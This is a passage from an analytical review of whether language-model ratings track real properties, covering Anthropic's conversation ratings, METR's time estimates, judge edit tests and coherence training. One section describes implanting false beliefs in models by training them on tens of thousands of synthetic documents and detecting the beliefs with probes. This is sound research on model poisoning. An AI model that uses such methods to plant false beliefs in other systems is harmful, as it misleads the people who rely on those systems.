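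A model can have access to a question and still rate its difficulty poorly, however. The models in An and Wang's study had written the questions themselves, but their difficulty labels barely predicted students' errors. This may be partly because most of the questions were easy for the students. The 38 tasks that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used had a wider range of difficulty, including some that models nearly always failed and some that they nearly always got right. It is much easier to tell a chess problem from a question about chemical elements than to tell which of two similar statistics questions more students will miss. Ratings of 100 questions from many fields could therefore predict errors well overall and still be of little use within any one field.

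The amount of data also differed. Researchers can compare ratings of individual answers with thousands of outcomes, but self-reports about general habits provide only one data point per model on each trait. This makes the estimates for individual traits imprecise, but it doesn't explain why the average across all five was so low when people and judges agreed reasonably well with each other.

Concrete wording seems to matter less than one might expect. Verbosity, the easiest of the five traits to observe, had the best match with people's ratings, but not with the number of words.

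A more direct test would show a model a specific request, ask it how cautious its response will be, and compare that prediction with its response in a separate session. The trait would be the same as in the general self-reports, but the model would see the case it is rating. If the predictions were much more accurate than the general self-reports, access to the case would be the likely reason. Ratings of real conversations, such as Anthropic's, are also based on specific cases, but there are often no known correct answers to check them against.

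## Ratings of complexity and success in real conversations

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has used Claude to rate a large sample of real conversations so that its economists can study how AI affects work (Anthropic, 2026). In the resulting *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) defend the ratings partly by pointing to their coherence. They found "intuitive and consistent" relationships among the ratings, which they take as a sign that the ratings capture relevant aspects of how people use Claude. They claim only that the ratings are accurate in direction, so that conversations rated more complex do tend to be more complex, and they warn against treating any of the measures as exact.

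### How Claude rated a million conversations

The researchers sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered the same questions about each conversation. For example, it estimated how long a competent professional would need to do the work without AI, and how many years of education someone would need to understand the user's prompt and Claude's response. It also rated how much decision-making the user left to Claude and judged whether Claude completed the task. The table shows the results for Claude.ai.

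| Claude's rating | All conversations | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a professional would need | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Time the user spent with Claude | 15.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| User could have done it alone | 88% | 82% | 96% |
| Education needed for the prompt | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Education needed for the response | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.4 years |
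| Autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Success | 67% | 61% | 78% |

The researchers chose the questions by writing several versions and comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts, which they could read because users had submitted feedback on them. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They revised or dropped the questions that did badly and kept nine new ones. A simple question about success matched the human ratings better than a more nuanced one. Letting Claude reason before answering helped substantially only for autonomy and the two time estimates.

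This comparison is outside evidence for the new ratings, but the report doesn't give the number of transcripts or a figure for how well Claude and the researcher agreed. Choosing the versions that agreed best probably makes the agreement look better than it is. The researcher also read the same text as Claude, so both may have treated a user's thanks as a sign of success.

### Longer tasks and lower success

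Anthropic grouped the conversations by work task, using a US database of what people do in each occupation. On the API, Claude rated about 60% of requests as successful for tasks it estimated would take a person less than an hour, and roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. A line fitted to the data reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the success rate fell so slowly with task length that the line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours.

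Both explanations of coherence lead us to expect rated success to decline as estimated task length rises. If the ratings track length and success, longer tasks should fail more often because there is more to get wrong. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, has found this on benchmarks with fixed tasks. If the ratings follow surface cues, a request with many parts and a lot of technical language could lead Claude to estimate more hours and to suspect that something went wrong.

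Accurate success ratings wouldn't necessarily fall as tasks get longer, because users choose which tasks to bring to Claude and might bring only the long ones they expect to succeed. Anthropic acknowledges this selection and adds that better models might not raise success rates, since users may respond by bringing harder problems.

The steeper decline on the API could also arise because Claude saw only one prompt and one response per record, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. A response that completes one step of a five-hour project may look like a failure on its own, even if later responses finish the project. Anthropic suggests instead that conversation helps users break long tasks into steps and correct mistakes. Both explanations could be true, but we can't determine from the ratings how much each contributes.

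### Software and personal requests

Claude rated 61% of software requests and 78% of personal ones as successful. Claude's other ratings suggest that software requests are harder, so we would expect this gap if the ratings track success. The gap could also arise if the ratings depend on surface cues, because technical vocabulary could raise the ratings for education and time while lowering the one for success. The comparison is weak evidence for either explanation because, with only two groups, two unrelated ratings would differ in the expected direction half the time.

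Failures may also be easier to see in software than in personal requests. When code doesn't run, the user often pastes in the error message, but someone who gets bad advice about organizing their week may never mention it. Suppose Claude succeeds at 55% of both kinds of request and recognizes every success. If it also recognizes 87% of the failures in software but only 49% of those in personal requests, it will rate 61% of the software requests and 78% of the personal ones as successful, a difference due entirely to how visible the failures are.

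### The education levels of prompts and responses

The strongest correlation in the report is between the education needed to understand prompts and the education needed to understand responses (0.925 across countries and 0.928 across US states). We would expect this if the ratings are accurate and Claude adapts its language to the user, but also if the ratings follow vocabulary, since a prompt and its response are about the same subject and share many words. One model rated both sides, so its rating of the prompt could also have affected its rating of the response.

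However, technical words do make a text harder to understand, so ratings on this measure could be quite accurate even if they are based on wording. The correlation gives much less support to Anthropic's further suggestion that how people prompt Claude determines how effective it can be, because a response that requires a degree to understand isn't necessarily more useful.

In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) calls this measure "reading level" and reports a correlation of 0.87 across conversations. Responses were about one year above prompts on average, but the gap depended on what the user wanted. It was 2.6 years for images and graphics and close to zero for blog posts and academic papers. If Claude had given each subject an education level and applied it to both the prompt and the response, there would have been no gap. But Claude may have been responding to style, since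 people often write short, informal prompts and get polished prose back.

Across countries, conversations with more sophisticated prompts had lower success ratings, but across US states they had higher ones. The relationship across states was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other measures. They suggest that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks. That is plausible, but if the researchers could have explained a relationship in either direction, finding one does little to show that the ratings are valid.

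### Checks against education and time records

Appel and colleagues also cite two checks against data that did not come from Claude. In the first, they compared the education ratings of prompts with US survey data on the share of workers in the matching occupation who have at least a bachelor's degree, and found that the two rose together. Their chart averages the data into 20 groups, so it doesn't show how far individual occupations depart from the trend.

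Workers' education is an external criterion, but a rating based only on the subject would also pass this check. Claude both rated the conversations and matched them to occupational tasks, so a conversation full of legal terms would get a high education rating and count toward lawyers, who have a lot of education. The check therefore supports comparisons between fields, but it doesn't show that Claude can distinguish an easy legal question from a hard one.

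In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic researchers first had Claude estimate times for 1,800 conversations using different wordings of the question, for example replacing "employee with appropriate skills" with "skilled professional". Estimates from the different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The researchers noted that such agreement matters little if the estimates don't correspond to reality.

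They then tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. The projects' developers had estimated the time in advance and recorded how long the work took. The table shows how closely each set of estimates correlated with the recorded times.

| Source of estimate | Correlation of ranks | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
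| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's time estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. This is fair for ranking tasks, but on the logarithmic scale Claude's estimates accounted for 21% of the variation in recorded times and the developers' for 45%. Claude saw only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the project. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. If it did the same with conversations, tasks it rated at five hours may often have taken longer, so the 3.5-hour mark for 50% success is quite uncertain even if the success ratings are right.

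This is the best evidence for any of the ratings, but the test differed from how Anthropic uses them. In the index, Claude reads a finished conversation and reasons before it answers, but in the test it read a short description and gave only a number. The test also covered only software and did not check Claude's estimates of how long users work with it. Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks real-world data to validate the estimates for conversations.

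METR (2026) ran a test that was closer to this use. GPT-5 read compressed transcripts of coding sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates correlated at 0.83 with 34 human estimates on a logarithmic scale and were usually within a factor of two or three of them. But the test used a different company's model and a small sample, and the human figures were themselves estimates, mostly from the people who had done the work. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates times from code changes instead of transcripts, cautions that METR's result doesn't transfer directly to its own figures. Nor does the result transfer directly to Claude's ratings of legal or personal conversations.

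### What supports the success ratings

Apart from the small comparison with a human researcher, the success ratings rest on Claude's own judgment, as do the ratings for autonomy and for whether users could have done the task alone. The success ratings matter most because Anthropic uses them to adjust its economic estimates. This adjustment lowered the implied growth in US labor productivity from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 based on Claude.ai, and to 1.0 based on the API. In a short summary of the report, Anthropic writes simply that Claude "successfully completes" 66% of tasks that require a college degree.

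METR's experience shows why success is hard to judge from a transcript. METR told GPT-5 to count a request as successful if the user thanked the assistant or moved on without complaint, and as failed if the user said the result was wrong. GPT-5 tended to assume success even when a user quit without objecting. It also judged each session separately, so it missed cases where someone later undid the work or started again. METR did not validate this part of the method. Claude may have had different instructions, but it had the same kind of evidence.

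Later editions of the index provide some indirect evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had joined at least six months earlier had success ratings about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kinds of task, and about 4 after also controlling for the model, the country and the type of use. Join dates come from account records, so this isn't just agreement between two of Claude's ratings. If the ratings track success, we would expect experienced users to get higher ratings, both because they have had practice and because people who kept failing would have left. But experienced users may also write in ways that make a conversation look successful, such as by stating clearly what they want.

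Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to an external criterion. It examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool, for verifiable evidence of success, such as code that passed its tests or that the user saved to a project. A test result is better evidence than a model's opinion, although code can pass weak tests and still be wrong. Most personal conversations have no such evidence. The main text of the June edition of the index doesn't add a check of the success ratings against outcomes.

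### A test of the success ratings

Anthropic could settle much of this by comparing the ratings with what happened after the conversations. It would need a random sample of conversations from each kind of use, with the users' permission. Engineers could run the code against tests they wrote without seeing Claude's solution, and specialists could check factual answers. For personal requests, Anthropic could ask users a week later whether the result did what they needed and whether they had to redo it. For the June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their usage while protecting their privacy, so it may be able to ask about particular conversations in a similar way.

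The important figures would be the share of real successes that Claude rates as successful, s, and the share of real failures that it also rates as successful, f. If Claude rates a share R of conversations as successful, the true success rate is

(R − f) / (s − f).

In the example where failures were easier to see in software, s is 1, and f is 0.13 for software and 0.51 for personal requests. The formula then gives a success rate of about 55% for both. With 400 real failures of each kind, the researchers could estimate each f to within about 5 percentage points, enough to detect a difference this large.

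They should also calculate s and f separately for short and long tasks, and for conversations that end with thanks, a complaint or neither. If Claude approves failed work much more often when the user thanks it, its ratings depend partly on politeness. The ratings track success well enough to compare different kinds of task if Claude rarely approves failed work, however the conversation ends, and rarely rejects successful work. Some requests, such as those for emotional support, may have no agreed standard of success, so the researchers would first have to decide what Claude should rate.

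## Experiments that separate the property from its surface signs

In an experiment, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same, either by choosing what a model learns from or by editing the text it rates. Nobody can do this with a real conversation, for example by making the task harder to see whether Claude's success rating falls.

### Training models on consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In one condition, each wrong answer was a random draw from a set of possible errors. In another, a single false rule produced all the wrong answers, so they were as consistent with each other as the right ones.

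The obvious test is whether a model gives the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, but this is misleading when the errors vary. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are right and the rest are spread evenly over five wrong answers. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%, so the right answer wins every comparison. Krestnikov therefore calculated the right answer's share of the total probability of all the possible answers:

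share = P(right) / (P(right) + Σ P(wrong)).

A model that reproduces the frequencies has a share of 50%, however many wrong answers there are. The table shows the shares for models of different sizes.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | Varied but predictable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 50.2% | 47.3% | – |
| 12 million | 57.6% | 49.2% | – |
| 86 million | 59.4% | 50.1% | – |
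| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

All but the smallest model somewhat favored the right answers when the errors were random, but none did when the errors followed one rule. The models with at least 418 million parameters differed from the smaller ones in architecture and training data, so the table doesn't show whether the preference grows or shrinks with size.

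On another dataset, which gave each problem a right and a wrong solution, only the 86-million-parameter model favored right answers over random errors. It did so 59.0% of the time, although the right answer won 87% of comparisons with a single wrong one.

In the last column, the wrong answers came from the same set as the random errors, but the last digit of one number in the problem determined which one appeared. A model could learn this pattern, and the right answer's share then fell below half. The models may just have been less confident in the right answer, rather than preferring the errors. At 474 million parameters, the right answer still had 65% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected.

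The frequency of the false rule had a large effect. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when the rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of comparisons when it produced 80%. These comparisons are fair because the rule gives only one wrong answer per problem.

Random errors tend to conflict with each other, but errors that come from the same false rule can agree. A model that learned mostly from such a rule could therefore give answers that fit together well, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal the mistake.

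Krestnikov found something similar with Wikipedia paragraphs. When names were replaced with other names by one fixed scheme throughout the text, models preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of comparisons, which is about chance.

The evidence that models prefer truth to random errors is weaker than the evidence that they don't prefer it to a consistent false rule. In a 413-million-parameter model with an older design, the right answer's share was only 51.2%. Krestnikov has also withdrawn several claims from the first version of the paper, including that the preference appears in models of every size and that it depends on how complicated the false system is. He makes no claims about commercial models, which learn many facts that conflict with any particular false claim. Those conflicts could make a consistent falsehood harder to sustain.

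### Implanting a false belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that already knew a great deal. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model generate about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and academic papers, from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

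One of the claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. For most of the 24 claims, the model's answers on such tasks usually fit the false claim.

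The researchers also challenged the beliefs by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and by having another model argue against the claim over several turns. Neither changed its answers much, except on the least plausible claims. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

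The model's answers about ovens, kitchens and budgets agreed about as much as they would for a true belief, so agreement alone gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 in Bayes' rule. Achieving this took the researchers a lot of work. Few false claims have tens of thousands of varied documents supporting them, although some popular myths might. The descriptions also included some of each claim's implications, so the model may have read some of what it seemed to infer.

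Coherence checks were more useful when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. That contradiction would have alerted someone who didn't know which law was right. Checking related answers can expose a false belief that conflicts with much of what a model has learned elsewhere, but a plausible false belief may not conflict in this way.

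The checks also revealed a weakness in a cruder way of implanting claims. When the researchers directly altered the parts of the network that stored a fact, often only one consequence of the fact changed.

Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true from false statements by a model's internal activity. These probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then trained other probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods and tested them on new topics. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves a claim, because it may detect a quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words that express surprise.

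A model can reason consistently from a false claim that it has read only once. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about ten thousand false facts, with a statement of the relevant fact before each document. When they then put a new false fact in its prompt, the model treated it as its own knowledge on 86% of simple questions, compared with 9% before training. When asked about consequences or for rough estimates, it answered in line with the new fact nearly as often as models trained on that fact alone, except when the fact concerned events after its training. It also abandoned the fact more easily than those models did when users objected.

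Sutradhar and Roger also found that implanting facts one at a time, as Slocum and colleagues did, made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. A false belief could therefore leave traces in a model's answers to unrelated questions, even when all its answers about the topic are consistent.

### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

Few people who use a model's ratings can control its training, but anyone can edit the text it rates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven model judges in four domains on whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. They edited claims in two ways. Some edits made a claim go further than the evidence allowed, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others changed only its style. They then measured

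S = P(the verdict stays the same after a style edit)

R = P(the verdict changes after an edit to the property).

S measures stability, which is how often a judge keeps its verdict after a style edit, and R measures responsiveness, which is how often it changes its verdict after a property edit. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Every other combination is also possible, because no edit belongs to both groups. Even perfect stability therefore doesn't guarantee any responsiveness.

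This proof shows only what is possible, so stability and responsiveness could still occur together in real judges. To test whether they do, the researchers needed to know which edits changed the property. Three people independently compared the original and edited claims without knowing which was which, and the researchers kept only the edits that at least two of them read as intended.

They also had to make the judges comparable, since a judge whose verdicts change easily will have a higher R and a lower S. They asked every judge for numerical grades, used a cutoff to turn the grades into verdicts, and chose cutoffs that kept S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The table shows how often each kind of edit changed the verdict.

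| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| **Changes the property** | |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighboring field | 44.5% |
| Removal of a condition | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removal of a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| **Changes only the style** | |
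| Different order | 8.4% |
| More or less formal wording | 5.3% |
| Different format | 2.9% |

These judges responded to the property, since a verdict was about six times as likely to change after a property edit as after a style edit. But they missed about two thirds of the property edits. If an edit is equally likely to be of either kind, a changed verdict raises the probability of a property edit from 50% to 85%, while an unchanged verdict lowers it only to 42%.

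Two judges illustrate why repeatability is weak evidence that a judge tracks the property. Llama 4 Scout repeated its grade 97% of the time but detected only 9% of the property edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade only 41% of the time but detected 56% of the edits, more than any other judge. Part of the difference in repeatability may come from how finely the judges graded, because a judge that uses more of the scale will give exactly the same grade less often.

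The 0.319 figure may understate what models can do, because most of the judges were small or inexpensive, many of the edits changed only a word or two, and the cutoffs favored stability. The 0.945 figure may be too high, because none of the remaining style edits mainly changed length, one of the best-known surface cues.

The researchers had tried to include edits that changed length. The model that wrote them padded sentences with phrases like "as is often observed", which sound empty but add a claim. In 67% of the first batch of 46 edits, most of the human readers thought the edit had changed what was claimed. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%. But the readers still disagreed about whether describing a thing more precisely changes what the sentence claims about it, so the researchers excluded all the edits that changed length.

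### How far surface features alone can go

Researchers usually test judges by comparing their verdicts with existing labels, such as people's votes on which of two responses is better. Chen and colleagues tested how well a program could reproduce such labels using only surface features of the two responses, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public sets of labels, it was right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

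The highest figure, 67%, was for people's votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions and responses. A model judge that agrees with those votes at the same rate may therefore not be assessing quality at all. But people may prefer longer responses because those responses contain more useful information, so the votes are not necessarily wrong.

Another set, RewardBench, tried to remove the influence of length by using pairs in which the better response was generally not the longer one. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter response is right 60% of the time. The program did worst on RM-Bench, which combines each pair of responses with different levels of style.

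### Confirming an edit by its effect

When a property has measurable outcomes, researchers can use them instead of readers' judgments to check whether an edit changed the property. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare easy and hard questions and propose reasons for the difference. They measured difficulty by how often thousands of other models answered each question correctly. They then edited questions to match a proposed reason and checked whether accuracy changed.

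One reason was that a problem involves four or more separate things. The researchers made a problem about buying three kinds of clothing harder by adding a fourth, and a problem about four dogs easier by removing one. Across all the reasons, edits meant to make grade-school mathematics problems harder lowered accuracy from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make them easier raised it from 26% to 58%. For logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 61% to 37% and rose from 37% to 65%, respectively. Some individual edits failed, including 29% of those meant to make a mathematics problem harder.

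Even an edit that has the intended effect can change other things too. Adding a fourth kind of clothing also makes the problem longer, and *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models generally do worse on longer mathematics problems. It is unclear whether length itself causes errors or just tends to accompany complexity.

Cui and colleagues also asked two strong models to predict the difficulty of questions after seeing ten examples. On the mathematics problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions explained 35% of the variation in difficulty and Claude Sonnet 5's explained 4%. On a set of commonsense questions, Gemini's predictions were less accurate than giving every question the average difficulty. The models may have ranked questions better than these figures suggest, because the measure also penalizes predictions that are in the right order but too high or too low. A useful next step would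 be to have the models rate both the original and edited questions, to test whether their ratings follow a change in difficulty that other models' errors have confirmed.

### Holding frequency constant

Some properties are difficult to edit. Wings are part of what makes something an airplane, so nobody can rewrite "airplanes have wings" to make wings a feature that most airplanes just happen to have. Hu and colleagues therefore controlled statistically for how common each property was. This method works only if researchers choose and measure the right cue.

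They first confirmed that people make the distinction by asking them to rate the truth of sentences on a scale from −3 to 3. Adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the rating of "airplanes have wings" only from 2.9 to 2.6, but lowered the rating of "airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6.

Hu and colleagues had only indirect evidence that the six early models mostly lost the distinction under this control. They measured the similarity between each early model's internal representations of the thing and the property, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions as people. The early models might have done better if they could have answered questions too.

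The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 avoids this problem. With frequency controlled for, the test statistic for the distinction was 2.05 for GPT-3.5, which is barely significant, and 5.18 for GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old.

Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models, including two reasoning models from 2026, how characteristic various properties were. Frequency was an especially poor guide in one comparison, which used 12 statements about characteristic properties that many members of a category lack, such as "Ducks lay eggs", and 12 about common but incidental properties, such as "Cars have radios". People consider the characteristic properties slightly less common on average (69% compared with 74%), so a rater who went by frequency alone would tend to rate them lower.

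After the researchers controlled for each model's own frequency estimates, seven of the twelve models still clearly rated the first group of properties as more characteristic. The two reasoning models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, separated the groups by more than 3 points on the same −3 to 3 scale. GPT-4.1 separated them by 1.5 points. Llama 3.1 70B rated the incidental properties 1.1 points higher, although this difference could be due to chance.

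With only 24 statements, the test may have missed real differences in some models. The question also included an explanation that a characteristic property need not be common, so the test measured whether models can apply the distinction when told about it, not whether they would draw it unprompted. Still, the results for the newest models are hard to explain by frequency alone.

In six smaller models, the researchers also changed the internal activity associated with how characteristic a property seemed, after statistically separating it from frequency and four other factors. Increasing this activity made all six models rate statements more acceptable, by 0.18 to 1.52 points per unit of change. A random change of the same size moved the ratings by at most 0.11 points. The models' judgments apparently depend on this activity, but the experiment doesn't show that the activity reflects what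 is really characteristic of ducks.

### A test for complexity and uncertainty

The same methods could settle much of the question about the model that rated 100 questions for complexity and uncertainty. For this test, let complexity be the number of considerations that a full answer must cover, and let uncertainty be how unsure well-informed specialists are of the answer. The researchers would write pairs of questions that differ in only one respect:

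| What changes | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Why do solar eclipses happen only at new moon? | Why do solar eclipses repeat in an eighteen-year cycle? |
| Uncertainty | Is the number of planets in the solar system even or odd? | Is the number of stars in the Milky Way even or odd? |
| Style | Why do solar eclipses happen only at new moon? | Why do solar eclipses occur exclusively at lunar conjunction? |

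The first pair ends with the earlier example of a complex but settled question, and the second ends with the earlier example of a simple question that nobody can answer. The questions in the third pair mean the same thing, because a lunar conjunction is a new moon.

Writers can match questions for length even when the questions differ a lot in other ways. *Ace-CEFR* (2025), a set of texts labeled by difficulty for language learners, gives the example of "The cat is here" and "His ire is epic". Simple measures of word and sentence length can't distinguish these sentences, but the second is much harder. Writers would still have to check that changing one feature hasn't changed others. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (2026), experts sometimes attributed an item's difficulty to features that nobody had meant to change,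 probably because longer sentences tend to have more complex grammar and rarer words.

Specialists who don't know the purpose of each pair should assess every question for complexity and uncertainty. The researchers should drop any pair on which the specialists don't mostly agree. Some might argue, for instance, that counting stars is more complex than counting planets. The researchers should also train a program to guess from length, word frequency and punctuation which question in a pair is meant to be more complex or more uncertain. If the program does clearly better than chance on new pairs, the pairs still contain a surface cue.

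The model would then rate every question separately, judging complexity and uncertainty in different sessions. The table shows how its ratings should change from the first question to the second under each of four explanations.

| What changes | Model tracks both properties | Model follows style | Both ratings follow uncertainty | Model infers uncertainty from complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Complexity rating rises | Neither changes | Neither changes | Both rise |
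| Uncertainty | Uncertainty rating rises | Neither changes | Both rise | Neither changes |
| Style | Neither changes | Both rise | Neither changes | Neither changes |

All four explanations could produce the same positive correlation on an ordinary set of questions, but each predicts a different pattern here. The pairs separately measure the weights that the earlier equation combined into one correlation. For example, the model with weights of 0.6 on the properties and 0.458 on the cue would raise its complexity rating by 0.6 standard deviations when complexity rose by one standard deviation, and by 0.458 when the amount of technical vocabulary did.

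Real models will probably show a mixture like this, so the researchers should report the size of each effect, not just whether it exists. They could also test complexity against style directly by comparing the question about the eighteen-year cycle with the one about lunar conjunction. A model that mainly tracks complexity will rate the first as more complex, while one that mainly follows technical vocabulary will give the second the higher rating.

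About 100 pairs of each kind should be enough. If the difference between the two ratings in a pair has a standard deviation of 2 points on the 10-point scale, the average difference over 100 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4 points. This precision matters most for the predictions that a rating will not change, because a study with too few pairs could easily miss a real change in the uncertainty rating.

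Even a model that passes might be recalling what people have written about eclipses and stars. The implanted facts show that this knowledge depends on the documents a model has read, so a model whose training text treated an open question as settled would probably rate it as settled. The researchers could add questions about invented evidence. For example, five laboratories might measure the melting point of a new alloy. In one version, they get 812, 811, 813, 812 and 812°C, and in the other, 812, 640, 955, 701 and 868°C. Only the measurements differ, and the model can't have read about the alloy, so if it rates the melting point as much more uncertain in the second version, it must be responding to the measurements.

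## What happens when coherence is enforced or trained

If coherence comes from tracking real properties, making a model more coherent might also make it more accurate. Researchers have tried this by correcting probabilities that contradict each other, training models to avoid contradictions, and using agreement among a model's answers in place of an answer key.

### A guaranteed improvement in squared error

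Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and also gives its opposite 0.6. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. If the event happens, the squared errors of the original pair add up to (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.52, and those of the corrected pair add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Both totals are the same if the event doesn't happen, so the correction improves the total Brier score either way, although a probability of 0.5 contains no information about whether the event will happen.

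The same holds for any incoherent set of probabilities. The result goes back to de Finetti, and Predd and colleagues generalized it in 2009. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short geometric proof. On a graph with the probability of an event on one axis and the probability of its opposite on the other, the coherent pairs lie on the line where the two add up to 1, and so do the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to every point on the line, including the outcome that occurs. Similar reasoning covers larger sets of events. It also works if we enforce only some of the rules of probability, which is useful because checking all the rules at once quickly becomes infeasible as the number of claims grows.

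The guaranteed gain depends on how incoherent the forecaster was, not on how much it knew. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 + g, the correction normally lowers the total squared error by g²/2. A model that answers 0.9 and 0.3 gains 0.02 whether or not the event happens, and so does a model that answers 0.6 twice. This helps explain why enforcing coherence reduced error about as much for random numbers as for the intelligence analysts' answers.

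The guarantee also covers only the total squared error across the forecasts. In the first example, if the event happens, the error for its opposite falls from 0.36 to 0.25, but the error for the event itself rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Correcting a group of related forecasts can therefore worsen the one someone cares about, which may be why ArbitrageForecaster did not reliably improve accuracy.

### Training a model to leave no sure profit

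A correction applied afterward leaves the model unchanged. Dragonevskiy instead trained models to give coherent probabilities, and argues that learning to predict text isn't enough to make them coherent. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and the other half deny it. The first group writes 80% of the formal text on the subject, and the second writes 80% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. More data or a larger model won't close the gap, because both numbers are correct predictions of the text. Training the model to give the same answer in both styles would remove the influence of style, a surface cue. But the answer might then be 0.5, the share of authors who assert the claim, whether or not it is true.

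The main experiment used a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The training objective was to minimize

task error + 0.3 × guaranteed profit + 0.5 × (p − t)².

The task was to answer factual questions with known answers. The profit came from bets on a statement and its negation, and from bets on the same statement posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English. The last term is a calibration term that compares the model's probability p with t, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

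An earlier experiment with four runs showed why the last term was necessary. Without it, the profit from negations almost disappeared, but half the runs became coherent without tracking the truth, and their accuracy fell to chance on questions that required combining several comparisons. Some of these models gave every statement a probability near 0.5, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts.

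The table shows the results of the later experiment on new questions. The control had only the task error in its objective.

| Measure | Before training | Control | Task and calibration terms | Full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | Not reported | 0.848 |

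The calibration term alone produced about 58% of the reduction in profit from negations. This makes sense because it teaches the model the correct probabilities for both a statement and its negation. The calibration term did not improve coherence between formats, so the improvement there came from penalizing the profit.

Training on the full objective cut the profit from negations to about a two-hundredth of the control's, but accuracy on facts was only 0.016 higher (95% confidence interval about −0.01 to 0.04, with ten runs of each kind). Nearly all the improvement over the untrained model came from learning the task, which the control also learned. Even if the difference is real, it may not come from coherence, because the calibration term gave the model extra information about which statements were true. The accuracy figure for training without the profit term would help settle this, but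 it is missing.

A repeat with Phi-3.5, a model from another family, produced a larger difference in accuracy (0.822 against 0.776), but the cause was just as uncertain. With the same settings, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed to an accuracy of 0.513. Dragonevskiy claims only that the training made the models more coherent without reducing accuracy.

### When a correction makes more answers wrong

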